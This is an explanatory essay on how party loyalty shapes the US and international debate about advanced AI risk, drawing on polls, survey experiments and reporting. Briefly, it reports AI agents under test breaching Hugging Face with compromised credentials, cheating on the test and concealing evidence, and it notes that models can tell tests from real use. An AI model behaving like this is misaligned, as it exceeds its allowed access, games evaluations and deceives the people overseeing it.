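# Political polarisation and the public debate about advanced AI risks

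## Advanced AI risk, party identity and what counts as distortion

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that the most capable artificial intelligence systems will cause serious harm, either because people use them to cause it or because the systems act in ways nobody intended. Alan Turing and other founders of computing worried about machines escaping human control. Governments took up the subject in earnest at a 2023 summit in Britain, and by the autumn of 2026 it had reached American election campaigns. Party identity, a person's sense of belonging to a party and sharing its opponents, can affect what they believe about the danger. Most research on such effects comes from the United States, where two parties win nearly every seat, so the findings may not hold in countries with several parties or looser party loyalties.

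### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use an AI system to do serious harm. For example, in November 2026 Google's threat analysts described a set of AI tools called exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). According to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, the software compared a program's code before and after a security patch, inferred which weakness the patch had closed, wrote an attack on machines that still lacked the patch, and launched it without human intervention at any step. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, so the harm was small compared with the worst that misuse could cause, such as help with a biological weapon.

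Google itself made the claim of a "first", and used the announcement to promote a defensive product. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) provides some official support for the wider trend, quoting an FBI alert about a different tool, ARTEX, which criminals had used since at least August 2026.

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. The case people now cite is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) breached it in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test and got in with stolen or compromised credentials. A panel of 40 experts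 appointed by the UN General Assembly published a brief on the incident in September. The panel concluded that the agents had pursued a goal their developers never assigned, which was to cheat on the test, and had gone to great lengths to hide the evidence.

Whether the July breach counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses the term for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, uses a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The July breach does not meet that definition, because people stopped it. The computer scientist Yoshua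 Bengio chaired the review and co-chairs the panel, so the two definitions do not come from rival camps. Two people who accept the same account of July can both reason well and still disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

Experts disagree widely about how plausible severe loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers find human extinction a plausible outcome. Others find such catastrophes implausible, because they expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Much of the dispute is over forecasts of what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The UN panel declined to predict severe loss of control or to treat the uncertainty as reassurance.

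There is less doubt that misuse is a problem, because criminals already use AI in attacks. Experts argue mostly about how large the problem is. They do not know whether attackers or defenders will gain more from the same tools, and they disagree about how much AI helps a novice make a biological weapon. One model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, but an attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

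### Three meanings of polarisation

"Polarisation" can refer to three different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Polarisation can mean that opinions move apart. Suppose 100 people rate the danger from advanced AI from 0 to 10, and everyone answers 5. Some years later, half of them answer 1 and half answer 9. Opinions have polarised in this sense, although the average is still 5. This can happen without a divide between parties, since each party may contain as many people who answer 1 as people who answer 9.

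Partisan sorting happens when opinions on an issue come to line up with party membership, even if average opinion does not change. For example, voters could become more divided by party over whether a developer should need a licence before releasing an advanced AI system, while overall support for licensing stays the same.

| | Party A in favour | Party B in favour | All voters in favour | Gap between parties |
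|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 of 100 | 0 points |
| After | 45 of 50 (90%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 60 of 100 | 60 points |

The overall figure is the same in both rows, but a Party B politician who backs licences agreed with most of her own voters before and disagrees with 70% of them after. The change from the first row to the second could have happened in two ways. Fifteen members of Party A may have come to support licences while 15 members of Party B turned against them. Or nobody may have changed their mind about AI, and 15 supporters of licences left Party B for Party A while 15 opponents moved the other way. Distinguishing between these requires surveys that re-interview the same people.

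Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, as distinct from disagreement over policy. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer". In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), for instance, participants rated their feelings toward Republicans and toward Democrats on sliders from 0 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm). A Democrat who rates Democrats 80 and Republicans 25 has a gap of 55.

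A similar gap can form over an issue as well as a party. The US survey in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) measured how warmly 1,800 people felt toward those who shared their position on an issue and toward those who opposed it. The average gap was 46.87 points, with a standard deviation of 35.71, so its size varied widely between respondents. This suggests that people can form sides, and dislike the other side, over a question no party has claimed, though the gap does not measure hostility between parties.

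### When a debate is distorted

A debate is distorted when loyalty to a party or another group moves people's judgements in a way that neither the evidence nor their own values would. None of the three conditions above is itself a distortion. Neither is anger, or the strong feeling and hard fighting that make a debate heated.

A debate can be heated without being distorted. For example, two senators who accept the same account of the Hugging Face breach might still shout at each other about licences for AI developers because one puts more weight on safety and the other on the cost to small companies. A courteous discussion is distorted if every speaker has taken their estimate of the danger from their party's leaders.

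A rough test of whether a person's judgement depends on party is to ask whether it would flip if the other party had put forward the same evidence and proposal. Party can influence the judgement through a party cue (a signal that a party or its leaders hold a position) or through identity-protective reasoning (judging evidence by whether the conclusion fits one's group, knowingly or not).

The test needs care because following a party is often sensible. A voter with little time who has found her party's record on technical matters sound learns something from its position. Following the party distorts her judgement when its position carries no information about the danger, or when she sticks to it after the evidence has turned against it. The test can be applied without knowing the true probability of a catastrophe, but it misses errors that both parties share, because swapping the labels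 then changes nothing.

### Four kinds of distortion

Party loyalty can distort how likely people think a harm is, which harms they discuss, whom they believe and which remedies they consider. Someone may err on one of these without erring on the others.

Party loyalty can push people's estimates of the likelihood of harm from AI too low or too high. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded from the July breach that people had neglected basic cybersecurity and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Someone who hears only the first lesson because her party is friendly to the industry will underestimate the danger, while someone who treats the breach as proof of coming extinction because his party campaigns against the industry will overestimate it. Leaders can also give supporters an estimate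 to adopt, as President Trump did when he dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" (The Straits Times, *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*).

A debate can be lopsided even when every statement in it is true, because attention is limited and some harms may get more of it than others. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) grouped 69 US news outlets by political leaning and counted the articles each group ran on each category of AI risk. It found an association between leaning and risk category using a chi-square test, which compares the actual counts with those expected if the two were unrelated. This result shows that coverage differs, but not how large the difference is or why it exists. Editors may have been serving readers' real concerns or avoiding a subject associated with the other side, and only the latter would be distortion.

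Surveys can hide the same problem. The questionnaire in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* combined four worries (job losses, losing control over our lives, military escalation and threats to humanity's existence) into one score, which averaged 5.15 on a scale from 1 to 7. Supporters of two parties could get the same score while fearing different things.

Hardly anyone can inspect an AI system, so most people have to decide whom to trust. It is fair to want confirmation of Google's claim about exploit_agent, because Google has an interest in selling defences. A messenger's politics are a much worse reason for doubt. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN brief at length, on a US site that advertises "progressive opinion". A conservative who discounts those passages because of the site's politics also dismisses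 the panel's findings. Trump blamed fears of AI on radical-left Democrats, according to a Bloomberg report that Asharq Al-Awsat's *لجنة علمية عالمية تؤكد أخطار الذكاء الاصطناعي* relayed. A supporter who accepts this will treat a scientist's warning mainly as a clue to how the scientist votes.

**Which remedies are considered.** After the November 2026 midterm elections, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, while Trump declared himself "100% in favor" of superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. If those became the only two positions, people would stop considering measures such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, which the UN panel took from aviation and medicine. That has not happened yet. The Republican senator Josh Hawley has a bill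 to make AI developers liable for harm, which fits neither position.

A popular measure can also fail to address the dangers of advanced AI. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the advocacy group Center for AI Safety, reported the results under the headline "US Voters Reject Data Centers in Midterms". Rejecting a data centre may settle a dispute over electricity or land, and enough rejections might slow the industry somewhat, but they do not test models for dangerous abilities or keep criminals from using them.

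### Why AI risk is exposed

Plenty of public questions divide parties. AI risk has several features that leave judgement unusually open to loyalty.

The evidence is technical, and often unclear even to specialists. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers frequently cannot trace how a given input leads a model to a given output. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a reassuring test result may not show how a model will behave once it is in use. Voters cannot check a claim about what an AI agent was trying to do, as they can a claim about petrol prices, so they have to take someone's word for it.

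Few people can check claims about the risks of advanced AI. Developers keep much of their training data and many internal test results private, and they have more capable systems in-house than those they release. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so almost no one else can replicate the work independently. A researcher who tested directly whether AI helps people make biological weapons might breach a weapons treaty, so researchers often use harmless substitute tasks. The people best placed to know are therefore often employees of companies with money at stake. This gives everyone else a reasonable ground for doubt, which also makes it easy to disguise partisan doubt as reasonable.

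The worst harms lie in the future, so there is no record of past cases from which to estimate how often they occur. Researchers rely on modelling, laboratory experiments and theory. A party can therefore maintain its account of the danger for a long time before facts contradict it. Bengio and colleagues call the problem for governments the "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave society unprotected. Both concerns are reasonable, so a party can adopt whichever suits it and sound prudent.

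The limited evidence goes out of date quickly. Their review, which drew on work published before December 2025, mentions no report of an AI system carrying out a real-world cyberattack from start to finish. Within a year, Google claimed to have found one. The review also concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but that was before the July breach. Anyone who wants to play down the danger can still quote the review accurately on both points.

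Finally, respected researchers hold almost every position on loss of control, so a party can choose among them. Its supporters can then feel, with some justification, that they are following the experts. To reject a finding that nearly all scientists accept, the party would have to attack science itself, or at least a great many scientists.

### The case for party conflict

Conflict between parties can also inform voters and hold governments to account. If both parties take the same line on AI, voters cannot choose a different one at an election. An opposition party gains from exposing the government's mistakes, so it has a reason to look for them. Agreement can be worse than conflict if it means neither party asks how well AI companies are managing the danger.

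In the 2026 midterms, for example, Democrats won the House and the Senate. Franzen (2026) wrote in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that this gave them new power to challenge the administration through investigations, spending negotiations and legislation. Even if Trump vetoes every major bill, they can hold hearings and press companies for answers, according to MeriTalk. This is directly relevant to the shortage of people who can check, because a congressional committee can compel testimony and documents that no outside researcher could obtain.

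The argument seems right to me only if supporters of both parties believe what an inquiry finds, a condition its defenders should accept. If each side trusts only its own witnesses, hearings produce little besides anger. An opposition also investigates hardest where the president is to blame and has less reason to examine its own allies. The example is American, and an opposition has fewer such powers where the governing parties control the legislature, as in most parliamentary systems. Inquiries backed by members of both parties are harder to dismiss, and MeriTalk expects Democrats to find at least some Republican allies on particular safeguards.

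## How far views of AI have divided by party

In 2023 Republicans worried about AI more than Democrats did. By the summer of 2026 Democrats worried more, although the share of all Americans who were worried was the same in both years. The parties differ widely when pollsters ask whether the government has done enough about AI, but much less when they ask how dangerous AI is.

### Concern changed sides

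Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It ran the latest survey in June 2026, and it counts independents who lean towards a party among that party's supporters. These are the percentages who said they were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | More worried party |
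|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | Republicans, by 13 points |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | Republicans, by 9 points |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | Democrats, by 1 point |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | Democrats, by 7 points |

Between 2023 and 2026, the figure went from 13 points higher among Republicans to 7 points higher among Democrats, a swing of 20 points. The national figure did not show this change because a ten-point rise among Democrats offset a ten-point fall among Republicans.

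The gap between the parties in worry about AI was smaller in 2026 than in 2023, despite a 20-point swing, so a person's party was a weaker predictor of whether they were worried. The gap narrowed until 2025, when the parties were almost level, and has since widened again, with the party that was less worried in 2023 now more worried.

Most of the change came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew found no significant change among moderate and conservative Democrats or among moderate and liberal Republicans. Liberal Democrats were about as concerned as Democrats overall in 2023 (45% against 46%), but by 2026 they were seven points above the party's average.

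The share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned about AI barely changed, from 9% in 2023 to 10% in 2026. As concern declined, most of the shift was to "equally concerned and excited", which rose from 31% to 40%. Few Democrats were more excited than concerned either (9% in 2026), so the parties differ in how far concern outweighs excitement.

The parties also switched places on Pew's question about jobs, though almost entirely because Democrats' views changed. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats did, and the national figure had risen from 64% to 71%. Most Republicans still expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, even though conservative Republicans may have grown calmer about AI in general.

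Neither question is about misuse or loss of control. A person can be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life because of schoolwork, fake videos or electricity bills. The series is therefore good evidence of how general feeling about AI has changed, but weaker evidence of what each party's supporters think about the most serious dangers.

### The gap depends on the question

In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about half of Republicans, according to Daily Sabah. But about 8 in 10 adults, including most supporters of each party, thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human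 control.

These answers are compatible, because someone can want people to stay in control of AI and believe that they will at the present speed of development. One Republican in New Mexico told the pollsters' reporters that she had "all the normal concerns" but that the speed did not really bother her. The question about human control also mentioned no trade-offs, and few people would call that goal unimportant. When the pollsters asked about aims that compete with safety, the parties differed again. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and on competing with countries like China, and Democrats put more on limiting environmental harm.

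The gap on speed may be unstable. When YouGov (2026) asked almost the same question between 29 May and 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. That 5-point gap compares with roughly 25 points in the AP-NORC poll a few months later. Between the two polls, heads of AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump resisted one, so Republicans may have moved towards his position. But the polls also differ on age. In YouGov's, adults under 45 were more likely than older people to call the pace about right, while AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Age patterns seldom reverse in a few months, so some of the difference between the polls probably comes from sampling and question wording.

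Four other polls also compare views by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March 2026. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, reports an online survey of 2,519 adults from 7 to 16 October 2025. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI* reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the Washington-based AI Policy Institute (AIPI) on 10 and 11 June 2026. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a national poll that political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran in April 2025. The table gives the percentage of each party who agreed with each statement, with the widest gap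 first.

| Statement | Source | When | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Daily Sabah | Published October 2026 | about 75 | about 50 | about 25 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| Government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues | April 2025 | 66 | 54 | 12 |
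| Government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | Fort Worth Star-Telegram | June 2026 | 76 | 64 | 12 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 56 | 49 | 7 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues | April 2025 | 60 | 53 | 7 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov | May–June 2026 | 71 | 66 | 5 |
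| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues | October 2025 | 49 | 47 | 2 |

The smaller gaps between the parties may be due to chance. If a poll randomly samples 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, and about half of each group gives a certain answer, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 7 points, and weighting usually makes it larger. A 5-point gap in a poll of that size could be chance, but a 24-point gap is too large to be explained that way.

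Questions about what the government has done tend to divide the parties more than questions about what it should do. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of poll results, includes a Quinnipiac University poll from April 2025 in which 83% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, a gap of 26 points. In the same month, Eichen and colleagues asked whether the government should strictly regulate AI and found a gap of 12 points. Later events cannot explain the difference, though the polls were run by different pollsters. The most likely reason is that Trump was president, and some Republicans who want stricter rules will be reluctant to criticise him by saying that the government has failed.

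The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better on regulating AI. That 65-point gap reflects opinions of Harris and Trump far more than opinions of AI.

The AIPI question had the opposite effect. Trump had signed an order on 2 June asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a federal security review, so a Republican could support a formal review a week later without feeling disloyal. Support was slightly higher among Republicans (64%) than among independents (63%). In YouGov's poll, too, independents were less likely than supporters of either party to say AI was advancing too quickly. That would be odd if views on AI shifted steadily from Democrats through independents to Republicans.

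Fewer polls have measured how people see the worst outcomes. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported an August 2023 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. By April 2025, as the table shows, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to express this concern on a similar question. That question used "will" instead of "could eventually", which probably explains why both parties' figures were lower. The gap between the parties shifted in the same direction as in Pew's series, but the shift is small enough to be due to chance.

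### Why pollsters call AI nonpartisan

The Annenberg release says that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue", based on a question with a 24-point gap between the parties. The claim is defensible if it means that majorities of both parties agree. Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* reports similar agreement on chatbots, with supporters of both parties more worried about too little government regulation than too much. But 53% of Republicans is a thin majority. A Republican politician who called for more regulation would have had the support of only about half of her party's supporters, compared with more than three-quarters for a Democrat.

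By American standards, AI is one of the less divided subjects. The 65-point gap over Harris and Trump on AI was the smallest of the eight that Annenberg's researchers measured, while the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. About 22% of each party's supporters said the two politicians would have done about the same on AI, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. Similarly, AP-NORC found that about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better equipped to handle it.

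Eichen and colleagues compared Democrats and Republicans after adjusting for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology, and found that party had no significant effect on support for regulation. Most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. The result means that party adds little to predicting support for regulation once you know a person's ideology, which is consistent with the 12-point gap between the two parties' voters overall.

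Timing also explains some of the disagreement. Eom and colleagues call AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue", and their figures on risk to society support this: 48.7% of Democrats, 49.5% of independents and 47.0% of Republicans rated AI very or extremely risky. They published in June 2026 but collected the responses in October 2025. Pew's 2025 figures were also almost level between the parties. The Wisconsin result is probably accurate for 2025, when the parties' views crossed, but a poor guide to 2026.

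In the Wisconsin survey, views of AI's risk to society differed more by age than by party. Among adults aged 18 to 25, 57.4% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 and over. Democrats and Republicans had almost identical views of the risk, but 54.3% of Democrats supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 44.6% of Republicans.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

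The difference between judging the dangers of AI and choosing a remedy predates the current debate. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about most of AI's effects. They differed much more over policy, with Democrats more supportive of many measures, from safety rules for AI systems to higher corporate taxes. In 2022, 75% of Democratic officials and 43% of Republican officials thought the government should regulate AI. A year later, support had risen to 84% and 68%, halving the gap to 16 points.

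In Pew's 2022 survey, ordinary Republicans were 14 points more likely than Democrats to be worried about AI. But Republican officials were far less willing than Democratic ones to regulate it. The comparison is loose, because officials are not a sample of voters. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, a study of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents, found that the two groups' expectations of AI differed systematically. Still, the American figures suggest that a party can be both worried about AI and wary of regulating it. Many Republicans are sceptical of government regulation, and applying that principle to AI is an ordinary disagreement about values, not necessarily a distorted reading of the danger.

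The narrowing between 2022 and 2023 also shows that a party gap can close quickly. Hatz and colleagues link the rise in support to ChatGPT's release but acknowledge they cannot rule out other influences. They surveyed a new sample of officials the second time, so they cannot tell how many individuals changed their minds.

### Beliefs about who gains and who loses

*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) asked people what they think AI does to the economy, whereas most polls ask whether people like or fear it. YouGov surveyed 3,025 Americans and 3,031 Canadians between 16 and 27 November 2023, of whom 5,027 answered fully enough to be included in the analysis. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT and read about a company adopting this kind of AI. They then predicted how it would affect the company's profits, the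 demand for its products, the products' quality and price, workers' skills, inequality between workers in the same occupation, wages and hiring.

Borwein and colleagues used latent class analysis to find patterns in the answers. This method assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical set of answers. It looks for groups within which a person's answer about wages does not help predict their answer about prices, and then estimates each respondent's probability of belonging to each group. Researchers have to choose the number of groups, and Borwein and colleagues chose four, partly because adding more improved the fit only slightly.

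Substituters, the largest group at 37.5% of respondents, expect companies to profit from AI while workers lose jobs and wages and consumers get worse products at higher prices. Complementers (33.5%) expect AI to make workers better at their jobs and to improve products, though they also tend to expect higher prices and less hiring. Another 17%, the Uncertains, mostly answered that they did not know. The remaining 12%, the Skeptics, expect AI to change little.

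American Substituters were more likely than Complementers to say they had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 and less likely to say they had voted for Joe Biden. When respondents chose up to three policies from a list of ten, regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular across all four groups. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to choose taxing AI, regulating it and reducing immigration, and less likely to choose education and retraining. Northeastern Global News reports that a survey by members of the same team found support for retraining across parties in both countries.

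Borwein and colleagues claim more than their data support when they write that these beliefs are "polarizing voters along existing partisan lines". A single survey can show that beliefs correlate with past votes, but not that the beliefs are driving voters apart. The sample also came from a volunteer panel, and the votes had been cast two or three years earlier.

Borwein and colleagues say it is far from settled which party gains from opposing or supporting AI, because the Trump administration has since formed a close alliance with the big AI companies. Pew's results on jobs suggest they were right to be cautious. The belief that AI will reduce employment, which is central to the Substituters' outlook, was more common among Republicans than Democrats in 2024, but by 2026 it was more common among Democrats. Borwein and colleagues also expected many Republican voters to keep seeing AI as a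 threat to workers whatever their leaders said, however, and 68% of Republicans still expect fewer jobs.

### Canada, Germany and other countries

In Canada, by contrast, Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted in the 2021 election for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with close ties to trade unions, and less likely to have voted Liberal. So in late 2023 the fear that AI would replace workers was associated with voting for the right in the United States and for the left in Canada. The belief itself does not seem to determine which party its holders support. The number of parties also matters. Canadians who distrust AI on economic grounds can choose a union-centred party that has few links to the technology industry, while Americans have no equivalent of comparable size.

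In March 2024, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence*) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans how important four features would be when choosing an AI service, on a scale from 1 to 7: accuracy, measures against dangerous or illegal output, efforts to reduce bias, and the promotion of positive social values. Americans rated measures against dangerous or illegal output 5.65 on average, and Germans rated them 5.29.

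Democrats in the United States and Green Party supporters in Germany rated all four features as more important than other respondents did. The link between party and these ratings was no stronger in the United States than in Germany. The only clear difference between the countries was on reducing bias, where party mattered more in Germany, by about a third of a point on the scale.

The comparison is uneven, though. Democrats made up 47.4% of the American sample, while Greens made up 14.6% of the German one. The Greens are a smaller party with a distinctive record on digital regulation, so the study compares one end of German politics with all the rest. It shows little about how supporters of the larger German parties differ from one another. The study also measured what people want from a product. Views on measures against dangerous output have some bearing on misuse, but preferences about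 chatbots are a poor guide to how likely people think it is that AI will escape human control.

Elsewhere in Europe, the division may depend more on people's work than on their party. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preprint on Western Europe, observes that workers highly exposed to AI tend to expect higher earnings and better prospects. Its author argues that this exposure is therefore more likely to weaken than to strengthen support for redistribution and the politicians who advocate it. Some office workers would then disagree with left-wing parties about taxes and benefits, even if they agreed with them about whether AI is dangerous.

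Jungherr and Rauchfleisch write that evidence on party and AI governance is scarce, especially across countries. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *What does the public think about AI*, which mainly reviews surveys from the United States and Britain, warns against generalising to other parts of the world. The crossing of the parties that Pew found happened in a country with two large parties and a president who had taken a strong position on AI. It would be a mistake to expect the same pattern in countries where several parties share power or where no leader has taken such a position.

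### What polls cannot show about cause

Nearly all of these surveys are cross-sectional, meaning they record people's views at one moment. If such a survey finds that Democrats are more worried than Republicans, the percentages fit at least three explanations equally well. People may have taken their view of AI from their party. They may have chosen a party partly because of views they already held. Or something else, such as age, education or occupation, may influence both their party and their view of AI.

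Jungherr and Rauchfleisch take the views of Green and Democratic supporters as a sign that party leaders help shape public attitudes. But people who already wanted strict rules for technology may equally have been drawn to the Greens. The researchers recognise that a cross-sectional design limits what they can conclude about causes, and they recommend experiments and studies that follow people over time.

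A repeated survey like Pew's is better because it shows when opinion moved, which rules out some explanations. For instance, the breach of Hugging Face cannot have caused the change Pew found, since it happened in July 2026 and Pew's survey was in June. But many other things changed between 2023 and 2026, including the president, his relations with AI companies and the technology itself. The timing is consistent with supporters following their leaders, but also with several other explanations.

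Some of the change Pew found may also come from people who switched party without changing their minds about AI. Suppose 46 of 100 Democrats are mainly worried about AI. For switching alone to raise that to 56, with the party staying the same size, ten Democrats who are not mainly worried would have to leave and ten people who are would have to join. A tenth of the party would have to be replaced in three years, and every switch would have to match the person's view on AI. That is hard to believe when so many voters trust neither party on the issue. Some people probably did switch, but most of the rise must have come from Democrats who became more worried.

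Polls that re-interview the same people could show how many have changed their minds. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, no dataset yet tracks how Americans' beliefs about AI at work change over time. The foundation is funding four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months, and Magistro (2026) says in *Mapping the Mindsets* that she and two colleagues will use them to track changes in the four types of belief. If the same people answer each time, the team will be able to see whether Republicans who stop fearing for jobs do so before or after changing their minds about their party. If each survey uses a new sample, the team will see only how the totals have changed.

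## How party loyalty changes judgements about a risk

Unlike polls, experiments can test whether people take their views from their party, because researchers randomly choose who hears the party's position. *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* (Tappin and Hewitt, 2021) reports that perhaps hundreds of survey experiments have shown that party cues influence opinions on policy. Researchers agree much less about why. People may follow a party because they trust it to know more than they do, or they may defend a conclusion because it belongs to their side.

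Someone who relies on a party for information should change their mind when better information arrives, but someone defending a conclusion will tend to look for faults in the new information.

### Trusting a party that knows more

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows how much a party's word should count for a voter who cannot check a claim about AI:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the evidence × likelihood ratio of the cue

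Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Prior odds express a person's belief before seeing a signal, and posterior odds express it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The signal raises belief in the claim if this ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1.

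Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The leaders of Party A then say that it could, and neither Ana nor Ben has any other evidence. Ana supports Party A, and thinks its leaders would say this 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Their statement therefore triples her odds, from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. Ben supports Party B, and thinks Party A's leaders would say this 20% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so his odds fall to a third of what they were, about 0.083, or a probability of 8%.

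The table also shows what happens if they then see a weak test result (a ratio of 2) or an overwhelming one (a ratio of 200).

| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the endorsement | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| After the endorsement | 43% | 8% | 35 points |
| After the endorsement and weak evidence | 60% | 14% | 46 points |
| After the endorsement and overwhelming evidence | 99% | 94% | 5 points |

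Ana and Ben apply the same rule, and the evidence makes both of them more concerned. But the weak evidence leaves them further apart in percentage points than the endorsement did. Only the overwhelming evidence brings them close together, and evidence about the worst dangers of AI is rarely that strong. Differences in trust can therefore keep people disagreeing for years without anyone reasoning badly.

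Ben's reasoning is consistent, but his ratio is harder to justify than Ana's, because distrust alone would not lower his estimate below 20%. If he thought Party A's leaders were just as likely to raise the alarm if it was false as if it was true, their endorsement would have a ratio of 1 and he should ignore it. To end up at 8%, he has to believe they are more likely to raise this alarm when it is false. They might, for instance, invent dangers to embarrass a company they dislike and keep quiet about real ones to protect a donor. But that is a much stronger claim than that they are unreliable, and I doubt that most people who treat an opponent's endorsement as a reason for disbelief have thought it through.

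Ana can also go wrong, because multiplying the ratios is valid only if the cue adds something to the evidence. If Party A's leaders are merely repeating a test result she has already read, she should not count it twice. If three of them repeat the claim and she gives each a separate ratio of 3, her belief rises from 20% to 87%, even though all three may have relied on the same briefing.

### Defending a conclusion

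In identity-protective reasoning, people treat a study as strong evidence if it supports their group's position, and find a reason to give it almost no weight if it does not.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain why it can make sense for an individual to adopt their group's view of a risk. One voter's opinion about nuclear waste or climate change has practically no effect on policy, so the voter loses nothing by being wrong. But a voter who disagrees with friends and colleagues on a subject their group cares about can lose those people's trust, and sometimes job opportunities. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*, give the example of a man at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City whose co-workers might shun him for worrying about the climate.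 An English professor in Boston who called the scientific consensus a hoax could expect similar treatment. If everyone protects their standing, a society will be slow to agree on facts it needs.

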